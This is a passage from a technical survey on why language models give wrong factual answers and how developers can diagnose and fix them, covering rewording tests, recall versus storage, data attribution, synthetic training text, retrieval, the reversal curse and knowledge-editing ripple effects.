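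The correction rates are averages for seven published methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and fix errors, and they count only errors that a method had flagged. Methods that supply outside documents corrected about 20% of confabulations. None of the methods used the rewordings, so the difference in correction rates between the labels doesn't simply follow from how the labels are defined. However, a question that the model gets wrong under every rewording is likely to be hard for most methods.

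To apply the test to the Boardwalk question, a developer first has to write rewordings that keep the meaning and give no hints, such as "Which group made its live debut at the Boardwalk?" "Which Britpop band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" gives a hint, because "Britpop" rules out The Smiths. Offering a choice between Oasis and The Smiths supplies the answer, and "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" changes the meaning by asking for the club instead of the band.

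Suppose nine rewordings produce The Smiths and one produces Oasis. The error is then a semantic illusion, but the evidence is weak because Oasis is a famous band that a model might name for any club in Manchester. Repeating the successful rewording several times would show whether the answer is stable. Asking about clubs where Oasis did not make its debut would show whether the model names Oasis for those too.

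If the model answers all ten rewordings wrongly and never expresses doubt, the error is labeled confabulation. If it names wrong bands nine times and says once that it isn't sure, the error is labeled expressed uncertainty. The confabulation label doesn't distinguish a missing fact from a learned falsehood, but the wrong answers may help to. A model that lacks the fact may well name a different band each time, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that has learned a falsehood is more likely to keep answering The Smiths. This is only a rough guide, since a model that lacks the fact can also make the same guess every time.

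In most of the study's semantic illusions, the model answered few rewordings correctly, with a median of 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not make the right answer more likely in general, but lucky guesses can still count as right answers. The opposite error is also possible, because testing another rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. It can never do the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of facts that such tests could not bring out.

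### Testing storage and recall separately

A model may have stored a fact even if no short question elicits it. Calderon and colleagues therefore test for storage with text similar to that from which the model probably first learned the fact. They cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the answer, typically leaving about 100 words, and ask the model to continue. In a second version, the passage ends with a direct question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version, again by getting more than half of its gradable responses right. The researchers don't let the model write out intermediate reasoning, which they call thinking, because it could then work out the answer from other facts.

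The test for knowing the fact is harder, since the model must pass all four questions described earlier. Calderon and colleagues combine the two tests into five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
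| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

In a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Thinking let them recall many of these. Smaller models had encoded far fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had encoded 15%, and the 27-billion-parameter version had encoded 77%.

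Obscure facts were often stored too. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. So when a model this strong gets an obscure fact wrong, the error is poor evidence that the fact is missing.

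The strict definition of knowing increases the number of recall failures, because it counts a model that fails only the reversed questions as not knowing the fact. The encoding test might not reveal this problem, because if the Wikipedia sentence mentions Oasis first, the model only has to supply the name of the club, which is the easier direction. Calderon and colleagues have some evidence that the link exists in both directions, since the models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when the answers were multiple-choice.

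A hundred words of context could also help a model guess the answer. The researchers used another model to select answers that the passage does not reveal, so the result depends on how well that model chose. The facts all come from Wikipedia. To repeat the test on other facts, a developer needs a text that the model probably saw in training.

### Why the studies disagree about missing facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models rarely lack the fact they need. But in a study that differed in almost every important way, Sadi and colleagues asked models for 111 facts again, each on its own, and the models got only 2 right.

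| Study | Models | What the percentage covers | Evidence that the model has the fact | Fact present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Strongest of 13, including GPT-5 | All tested facts from Wikipedia | Mostly right when given the source passage | 95–98% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Wrong answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA | One right answer under any tested condition | 62–64% |
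| Sadi and colleagues | ALLaM-2-7B, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-120B | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | Right answer to one fixed rewording | 2% |

Calderon and colleagues count all facts, including those the model gets right, while the other two studies count only errors. Missing facts can be a small share of all facts and still cause many of the errors. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors, so missing facts could still have caused a sizable minority.

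Model size explains part of the difference. ALLaM-2-7B, a small model, made most of the 111 errors, and the Gemma 3 results show how much more knowledge small models lack. But both right answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues came from ALLaM-2-7B, and the two larger models got none of their 39 items right. Those items were obscure questions that the larger models had already failed, so size alone would not have helped much.

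How each study defines having a fact probably matters more. Sadi and colleagues asked each question once, in one fixed wording, at temperature 0. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only 13–17% of rewordings corrected a typical semantic illusion. If that rate held for all semantic illusions, which made up 62% of the errors, a single rewording would correct only about a tenth of all errors. The 2% that Sadi and colleagues found is lower still, perhaps because their questions were harder. Their test shows that one plain question seldom brings out the right answer, but it can't show that the models lack the facts. Giving the same models a source passage for each of the 111 items would test that better.

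If a small model gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject, a reasonable first guess is that it never learned the fact. If the model is among the strongest and the fact appears on Wikipedia, it more likely learned the fact but failed to recall it.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

None of these tests shows where the answer "The Smiths" came from. A developer with access to the training text can search it for documents that contain both "The Smiths" and "Boardwalk", but a document can contain both names without saying that the band debuted at the Boardwalk. Tracing methods are meant to find the documents that made the answer more probable.

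Many of them compare gradients. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_u$ the loss on a training document $u$, and $\mathcal{L}_o$ the loss on the answer $o$, here "The Smiths". A small training step of size $\eta$ on the document lowers the loss on the answer by about

$$\mathcal{L}_o(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_o(\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_u) \;\approx\; \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_o \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_u.$$

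If the result is large and positive, training on the document makes "The Smiths" more probable. Training on one example can shift the answers to others, and this method uses that effect to search for the example that shifted a given answer.

Methods for tracing a model's answer to its training documents are hard to test because nobody normally knows which documents taught the model a fact. To solve this problem, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts. Tracing became less accurate when several documents stated the same fact or when distracting documents were present. A common falsehood will probably appear in many documents, which makes it harder to trace. They also found that the evidence usually sits in a small part of a document, and that standard methods lose it by averaging over the whole text. *Where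 Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients of the model's internal activations to trace an error to particular phrases as well as whole documents.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, added decoys, which were documents on the right topic with the crucial facts removed. They trained nine models on the documents and then tried to find which documents supported each answer. The best ordinary search method achieved a recall of 37.3% within its top ten results. Their own method achieved 52.2%, so it left nearly half of the supporting documents out of the top ten, even in a test with a known answer.

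Tracing seems to find more than similar words. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for these methods, it beat searches based on shared words or similar meaning. Earlier tests often favored such searches because the right documents shared so many words with the answer. When researchers removed the documents that tracing picked and retrained the model, its factual predictions changed the most. That is stronger evidence of a cause than a high score, but retraining a large model for every wrong answer would be far too expensive.

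*OLMoTrace* (2025) shows that tracing can work at the scale of pretraining, using a tool that searches trillions of training tokens. But tracing requires access to the training data, which most people who use a commercial model don't have. Finding "Oasis" in a relevant document proves that the right answer was in the training data, but the model may not have stored it.

### Training on a few failures

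Training can also be used to test why a model gets an answer wrong. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed this for the much smaller language models of the time, which did well on standard test sets but badly on "challenge" sets built to expose weaknesses. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few examples from a challenge set, then tested it on new examples from both the challenge set and the original test set.

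If the model improved on the challenge set and kept its original score, they concluded that its first training set had lacked variety. If neither score changed, they concluded that the model could not handle the task. A fall in the original score was harder to interpret, but it suggested that the two sets conflicted or that one contained a misleading pattern.

The researchers saw all three results. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some models failed when the researchers added "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training one of them on 100 of these altered examples closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered tests, without lowering its original score. Training on misspelled sentences barely helped. Training on 100 examples with numbers closed the whole gap but lowered the original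 score.

It seems unlikely that the model had learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules correctly answered over 80% of the number questions. For example, about a third of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label. The model could improve by learning such patterns. A model probably learned a similar shortcut in a reading test that added a misleading sentence to each passage. After 400 examples, it had closed over 60% of the gap but did worse on ordinary passages. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model could avoid it by ignoring the end of the passage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) later noted that the original work gave only limited insight into question answering.

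A developer could collect a few hundred questions about where bands first played, all of which the model answered incorrectly, then train it on 100 of them and test it on the rest. The two sets must cover different facts, because otherwise the model could memorize the answers. If it then gets many of the test questions right and still correctly answers the other questions it got right before, it probably already had those facts and needed help recalling them.

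If the scores don't change, Liu, Schwartz and Smith's 2019 interpretation would blame the model. That interpretation no longer works here because missing facts produce the same result, since knowing about one band's debut doesn't help answer a question about another's. 100 examples may also have been too few to improve recall, so it would help to run one of the questioning tests on the failures first.

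This method can only diagnose a group of errors, and the group may have mixed causes. If a third of the questions involve recall failures and the rest involve missing facts, the score can improve only modestly, and the average does not show which kind the Boardwalk question is. Scores can also improve because the model learned a shortcut, as with the number questions. If half of the test answers are "Oasis", a model that has learned to answer "Oasis" to everything will appear to have recalled half of the facts.

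## Adding examples for a fact the model lacks

If the model answers none of ten rewordings of the Boardwalk question correctly and can't fill in the name Oasis in a passage about the club, it probably lacks the fact, so new training text has to supply it. The simplest approach is to write one correct sentence and train on it many times, but a model can learn to recite a sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it.

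### Why one repeated sentence is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained a small model from scratch, with hundreds of passes through the biographies, until it could predict the first token of each fact over 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7% of these correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

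To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. A classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time after the person's name, but nearly every time just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned that a person with a certain birth date, birth city, university and major works at Meta, but not that Anya Briar Forger works at Meta. A question contains only her name, which is not enough for the model to produce the answer. Birth dates, which came straight after the name, were the exception, with 33% accuracy.

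Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Accuracy was 41% with new wordings in the original order, and 70% with the original wordings in five random orders. Order probably mattered so much because the fixed order had caused the problem.

These models were trained only on biographies. An ordinary pretrained model has already been trained on text about many bands and clubs in many different wordings, which could help it learn a new fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

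Repeating the same text is a poor way to teach facts to ordinary pretrained models. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia pages containing the answers to 3,449 obscure questions. Before this training, the model answered 7.4% correctly. Repeating the original pages raised this to 15.9%, rewording them to 25.7%, and turning them into questions and answers to 47.9%. Their method, Active Reading, raised it to 66.3%.

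### Writing varied text from a source

Current methods use a language model, called the generator, to write hundreds of versions of a page. The generator doesn't need to know the fact, because the prompt includes a source passage that states it. The developer should choose a passage that states the fact explicitly and check it for mistakes before generating text, since any mistake in it will appear throughout the training text.

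Four recent methods differ mainly in what they ask the generator to write. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, and *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL. Active Reading followed later in 2025. In *SPA* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues propose the newest method, Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation (SPA), as a simple baseline for other methods to beat.

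| Method | What the generator writes |
|---|---|
| EntiGraph | Discussions of how the people, places and other entities in the passage relate to each other |
| SEAL | Implications of the passage, after extra training that rewards the most useful ones |
| Active Reading | Text that follows study strategies the generator has first proposed for that passage, such as paraphrases or analogies |
| SPA | Seven fixed kinds of text: key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions and answers, a case study, a discussion and a teacher's explanation |

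SEAL's extra training works by trial and error. The generator writes five sets of implications for a passage. A separate copy of the model trains on each set and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The generator then trains on the set that led to the most correct answers. Each trial takes 30–45 seconds, and the method needs questions with known answers for every passage it learns from. SPA skips this training and runs the same seven prompts repeatedly.

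Tang and colleagues compared methods of generating training text from 200 short Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a reading test. Qwen2.5-7B generated 120 million tokens with each method, was trained on them, and then answered 974 questions without the passages.

| Training text | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Rewordings only | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers only | 89.6% |
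| Active Reading | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |

SPA and Active Reading differ by about ten questions, which could easily be chance. Plain questions and answers came within two percentage points of SPA, so a developer with short, simple passages loses little by training on questions and answers instead. Longer documents were harder. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about texts of around 5,000 tokens, SPA raised Llama 3 8B from 39.3% to 57.0%, while questions and answers alone reached 52.3%. EntiGraph's published result is 56.2%, but it used text from a different generator.

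Lin and colleagues suggest that variety in the training text itself helps, and their more successful methods produced less repetitive text. Coverage of the test answers doesn't fully explain the results, because generated questions and answers covered the most and still did worse than Active Reading. A stronger generator did not help in their test. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

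Variety doesn't require all seven of SPA's prompts. With 22 million tokens, using the full set achieved 87.7% on SQuAD, while using only implications and questions with answers achieved 88.2%. Implications alone achieved 85.5%. A mixture of statements and questions therefore seems a good starting point.

Allen-Zhu and Li found another reason to train on biographies and questions together. When their model saw the biographies and the questions about half of the people from the start, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. When the questions came only after the biographies, it answered 9.7%. They call the first kind of learning "abnormal" because the model learned facts from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies, but for someone trying to correct an error, the higher accuracy matters more than the order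 of learning.

### How much text to write

In SEAL's original setup, the generator wrote five samples per passage. Tang and colleagues report 58.2% for this setup on the 974 SQuAD questions and 70.7% with 27 samples, but they don't make clear whether SEAL or SPA wrote the 27. They used up to 3,200 samples per passage, about 4,000 times as much text as the passages themselves.

| Generated text for the 200 passages | Right answers |
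|---|---|
| 5 samples per passage | 58.2% |
| 27 samples per passage, roughly 1 million tokens | 70.7% |
| 22 million tokens (SPA) | 87.7% |
| 120 million tokens (SPA) | 91.3% |
| None, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

Each doubling of the text added about five percentage points between the first two rows, four between the next two, and one and a half by the end. By then the model did as well from memory as it did when given the passage. Stopping there is sensible, because more copies of a passage are unlikely to help with questions that the model can't answer even when given the passage.

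The figure for five samples is less certain than the others, because *Self-Adapting Language Models* reports 43.8% for SEAL on the same number of passages and questions. Tang and colleagues graded only the first paragraph of each response, because models often wrote irrelevant text after a right answer. But the untrained model scored about the same in both papers, so grading alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

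Some methods stop improving well before the model has learned everything in the passage. SEAL leveled off at around 74%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to repetitive text. The compression program gzip, which removes repetition, shrank SEAL's text about 19-fold but SPA's only about fourfold. Rewordings and generated questions also leveled off in the study by Lin and colleagues, while Active Reading was still improving at four billion words. EntiGraph's accuracy on QuALITY rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, up to 455 million tokens.

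Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found a similar curve for single facts. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed differently worded documents about them into the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was no better than chance for facts it never saw, and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents per fact, which ranged up to 1,000. Very little of this knowledge carried over to another language, so the documents should be in the language of the questions.

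A developer can't directly infer from these numbers how many examples a single missing fact needs, because the SQuAD passages contain several facts each, and Gaber and colleagues added their facts during pretraining, not fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found that small training runs are very sensitive to the learning rate and batch size. The developer could start with a few dozen varied texts and keep doubling the number until accuracy on unseen wordings stops improving. If accuracy never improves, it would be worth trying other training settings before writing more text.

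When Lin and colleagues added four or 16 times as many Wikipedia pages to the training set, the model answered fewer questions about the original pages correctly. They recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, even though the original pages then made up as little as 2.5% of the data. Ordinary text is usually included to help protect what the model already knows, and they don't know why it also helps the model learn new facts.

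### A training set for the Boardwalk question

A first batch for the Boardwalk fact might contain several versions of each of these.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement, band first | Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk. |
| Statement, club first | The Boardwalk was the club where Oasis first performed live. |
| Implication | Anyone who saw the first Oasis gig saw it at the Boardwalk. |
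| Explanation | Every famous band has a first night somewhere. The Boardwalk hosted that night for Oasis. |
| Discussion | One fan asks which band started out at the Boardwalk, and her friend tells her it was Oasis. |
| Question and answer | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? Oasis. |
| Reworded question and answer | Who chose the Boardwalk for their first ever concert? Oasis. |

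Many of the texts should mention the club before the band, because the original question contains "the Boardwalk" and its answer is "Oasis". The first statement in the table instead trains the model to predict the club from the band. The words around the two names should also vary. If "Oasis" always follows the same introduction, the model may learn to depend on that introduction, as it did with the biographies.

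Adding a few questions about other clubs, with their correct answers, would make it harder for the model to learn that Oasis is the answer to every question about a first gig. The developer should also keep some wordings out of the training set, such as "Which group made its live debut at the Boardwalk?", to test whether the model has learned more than the training sentences.

All seven examples contain the same fact and almost nothing else. A generator will tend to embellish them, perhaps by adding the date, the size of the audience or the name of another band on the bill. The model learns these details the same way it learns the fact, whether or not they are true.

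### How generated errors become hallucinations

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a factuality rate of 94.4% for a random sample of 150 sentences from EntiGraph's text, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6%. The full text has 455 million tokens. If the average sentence has 25 tokens and about 5.6% of sentences are false, the model trained on about a million false sentences.

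Most of the generator's mistakes might do little harm. If the generator writes "Oasis" 95 times and a different wrong band each of the other five times, training still strongly favors Oasis. A mistake the generator repeats is more dangerous, because the model learns to give it about as often as it appears in the text, as it does with falsehoods in the pretraining data.

Tang and colleagues print SPA's output for a passage about Sunnyside, a neighborhood of Fresno, California. The passage gives Chestnut Avenue as the western boundary and names Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue as major thoroughfares. The generated text about key concepts instead gives those two avenues as the eastern and southern boundaries. A model that learned this could confidently give a wrong answer about Sunnyside's borders, even if it previously had no answer.

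A smaller error appears more often. According to the passage, developers built most of Sunnyside "in the 1950s through the 1970s", but three of the seven generated texts have "the 1950s and 1970s", which leaves out the 1960s. The three texts came from different prompts, so varying the prompts did not prevent the generator from repeating the mistake. The generator also added that Fresno is the fifth-largest city in California, despite the instruction to keep to the passage.

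For a single fact, a person can read all of the generated texts and delete anything the source does not support. For millions of tokens, the developer could have another model compare each text with the source, and a person could then check a sample. The manual check is still necessary because the second model may miss subtle changes that the generator made.

A model can also pick up new errors from accurate text if it learns the text only partly. When Lin and colleagues asked one of their less successful models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won in another year. The source document mentioned him, so the model had learned that he was connected with the award but not when he won it.

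### Training compared with retrieval

The alternative to training is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with training on events from 2024, which happened after the three models it tested had finished pretraining. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

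| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Training on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Training on questions and answers did best, but it had two advantages. Yang and colleagues cut the articles into short pieces and had two models write questions about each piece. They trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so a test question could ask nearly the same thing as a training question. The trained models also learned how to choose among four options, while the retrieval system got only three worked examples. The result shows how well training can work when the developer can predict what people will ask, but it's weaker evidence about unexpected questions.

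The comparison is also unfair to training on documents, because the models saw the original articles up to 20 times but never saw the rewritten versions that had helped so much in other experiments. The study did not include SPA or Active Reading.

Lin and colleagues partly compared training a model on facts with supplying them in the prompt. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% on the obscure Wikipedia questions after Active Reading, about the same as the 65.9% it scored without that training but with the right page in its prompt. But a 70-billion-parameter model with instruction training scored 90.6% when given the page. On questions about company finances, the smaller model scored at most 26.8% after Active Reading and 44.4% with the right document. The researchers supplied the correct document every time instead of having a system search for it, so a real retrieval system could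 do worse.

Neither study measured how much computation the two approaches use, but it can be roughly estimated. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as reading it. Generating SPA's 120 million tokens and training on them twice therefore takes about as much computation as reading 840 million tokens. The retrieval system in the study by Yang and colleagues added up to 4,000 tokens to each question. At that rate, retrieval would use as much computation only after more than 200,000 questions, not counting the search itself. Training on a few dozen examples of one fact takes very little computation, and most of the work is writing and checking the text. Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval also requires storing the documents and slows each answer.

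Retrieval is much easier to update than a trained model. If a fact changes, someone edits the page and the next answer can use the new version. A trained model needs new examples that outweigh all of the earlier ones. This makes retrieval a better choice for facts that change, such as who currently holds an office. Ease of updating doesn't matter for fixed facts, such as where a band played its first gig.

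Errors in the retrieved page are a serious problem for retrieval, and Yang and colleagues did not test their effect. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved text, so a model that followed it would repeat a wrong answer, such as The Smiths, if the text contained one. The Pythia models that Sadi and colleagues tested repeated nearly every falsehood in a supplied text, even when they had learned the right answer. A model that lacks the fact has even less basis for rejecting the page.

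Training on text generated from the same wrong page would also teach the model to say The Smiths, but the mistake would be harder to find and fix. A retrieval system can show which page it used, and correcting that page removes the error. Correcting the page doesn't change a model already trained on the generated text, so the developer has to train it on the right answer to override hundreds of varied statements of the wrong one.

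## Whether a learned correction carries over to other questions

A learned correction carries over easily to some questions and hardly at all to others. Suppose training has worked and the model now answers Oasis when someone asks the Boardwalk question in its original words. Other users will rephrase the question, start from Oasis and ask about the Boardwalk, combine the fact with others, or ask in another language. Some will ask about other clubs.

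### Rewordings

A correction usually carries over to reworded questions if the training text was varied. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings each of invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When they asked for the names in new wordings, the model answered correctly 96.7% of the time. In the study by Yu, Cao and colleagues, Llama-2 answered fewer than half of the reworded questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and facts, but the number of wordings probably explains much of the gap.

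Corrections also usually carry over to questions that use another name for the same subject. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023) studied model editing, which changes selected parameters to replace a single fact. After editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, they asked it about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name. The edited models passed at least 86.8% of these tests in every setting.

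### The reversed question

In their better-known experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on some facts with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of...") and on others with the description first, then tested it on each fact in both orders.

| Order in the training text | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

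The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more striking because training on facts with the name first had no detectable effect in the reverse direction. Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

The training loss may explain why a correction can fail to carry over to a question that reverses its order. A sentence that names Oasis before the Boardwalk trains the model only to predict the club from the band, but answering the original question requires predicting the band from the club.

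Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to make the model generalize to the reverse order. The 30 wordings of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the original order. The researchers also included facts about other people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. They tried models of several sizes, a larger dataset and a question-and-answer format, and still found no transfer. The model could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt.

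"The Reversal Curse" also reports a test of GPT-4 on real celebrities, without any new training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-5, about nine percentage points. That doesn't mean the reversal curse is gone for newly taught facts, since pretraining text may state a Wikipedia fact many times in both orders.

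Changing the training objective helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

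Even these successes may not amount to learning one fact that works both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. Models answered reversed questions correctly only if they had been trained to predict the name itself, and their internal states suggested that they stored the two directions separately. It is therefore best to treat the two directions as two facts when writing training examples. About half of the statements should put the club first and half the band first. This is needed for every corrected fact, because seeing other facts in both orders did not help.

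*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names does not always produce a valid question. "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" has one answer because Oasis had only one first gig. Several bands may have made their debut at the Boardwalk, which is why the original question asks for a *famous* band. A test that drops that word could mark a correct answer as wrong.

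### Questions that combine the correction with another fact

If the model used to say that The Smiths started out at the Boardwalk, it would probably have answered "Morrissey" when asked who sang in the band that started out there. After the correction to Oasis, it should answer "Liam Gallagher". The training text never mentioned singers, but the model already knew who sang in Oasis.

Researchers in model editing built the first large tests of whether a correction carries over to other questions. In one of these, RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only test questions whose original answers the model had known, so that a failure could not be due to the model not knowing the related fact. The scores below are for GPT-2 with three editing methods, except the score for aliases, which covers all models.

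| What the test checks | Example after adding a sibling for Prince | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | At least 86.8% |
| Logical consequence | The new sibling must have Prince as a sibling | 27–39% |
| Two hops, passing through the new fact | Professions of Prince's siblings | 17–38% |
| Two hops, ending in the new fact | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 14–39% |
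| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is unchanged | 34–39% |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | Varied widely |

In a sample of failed answers, at least 68% were new errors or abstentions, and the rest repeated the old answer. So the edits often disturbed related facts without correcting them. After edits with a method called ROME, the model GPT-J passed 53.8% of tests of logical consequences for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about well-known subjects, perhaps because so many other facts depend on them.

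*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used longer chains of two to four facts, replaced up to four facts in each, and asked questions that needed the whole chain. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before any editing. After editing with MEMIT, the method with the best recall, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Plain fine-tuning did worse, with 46.9% and 1.5%, although it could change only one layer and learned each fact from a single template.

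*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links whether a related answer changes to gradient similarity, a measure of how closely the parameter updates for the new fact and the related one align in direction. This is much the same quantity as the term $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$ in Ren's formula. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes to correlations in the model's internal representations. In both accounts, a change spreads to facts that the model represents or processes similarly, which may not be the facts that follow logically from the new one. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the hardest category.

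### Why a model can state a new fact but not use it

RippleEdits and MQuAKE tested small or old models, and editing methods have improved since, but the problem remains. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, locates it more exactly by separating two-hop questions according to where the new fact comes in the chain. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on one false fact at a time, such as that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, using a sentence that stated the fact and six rewordings of it. The models then repeated the new fact 97–100% of the time.

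The models correctly answered 81–89% of two-hop questions when the new fact directly supplied the answer. An example about Oasis is "Where did the band that recorded *Definitely Maybe* play its first gig?", whose answer is "the Boardwalk". Accuracy fell to about 30% when the new fact was only a step toward the answer. Asked for the official language of the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 replied "Latvia". Even with the original facts, the same models answered only 51–54% of these questions correctly.

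A test that mixes the two types of question can hide the failure. In Shi's main test for Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 questions ended in the new fact, and plain fine-tuning still scored 71% overall.

Shi's explanation concerns the bridge, the entity that connects the two facts, which is Latvia in this example. To get from a description such as "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship" to a language, the model has to represent Latvia internally at that point in the text, early enough for the remaining layers to look up the language. Fine-tuning trains the model only to output the word "Latvia" at the end. At layer 24 of 28, the model's state at the bridge was slightly farther from its normal state for the new country after fine-tuning than before.

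To check that this was the cause, Shi took the state that the original model produces when it reads a plain sentence about the new entity ("This is about...") and copied it into the bridge position. This change alone raised accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 21–28% to 54–55% for every training method he tried. Copying in the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

His remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds this target to the training loss. For a description $d$ of the bridge and the right entity $o$, the extra term is

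$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2},$$

where $h_t(d)$ is the state of the model in training at the end of the description, in layer $t$, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state in that layer when it reads the name $o$. The term is zero when the model represents the description exactly as it represents the name. A similar term holds the descriptions of three other subjects where they were.

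| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New fact and rewordings | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With practice questions written by another model | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| With two-hop questions written by the model itself | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

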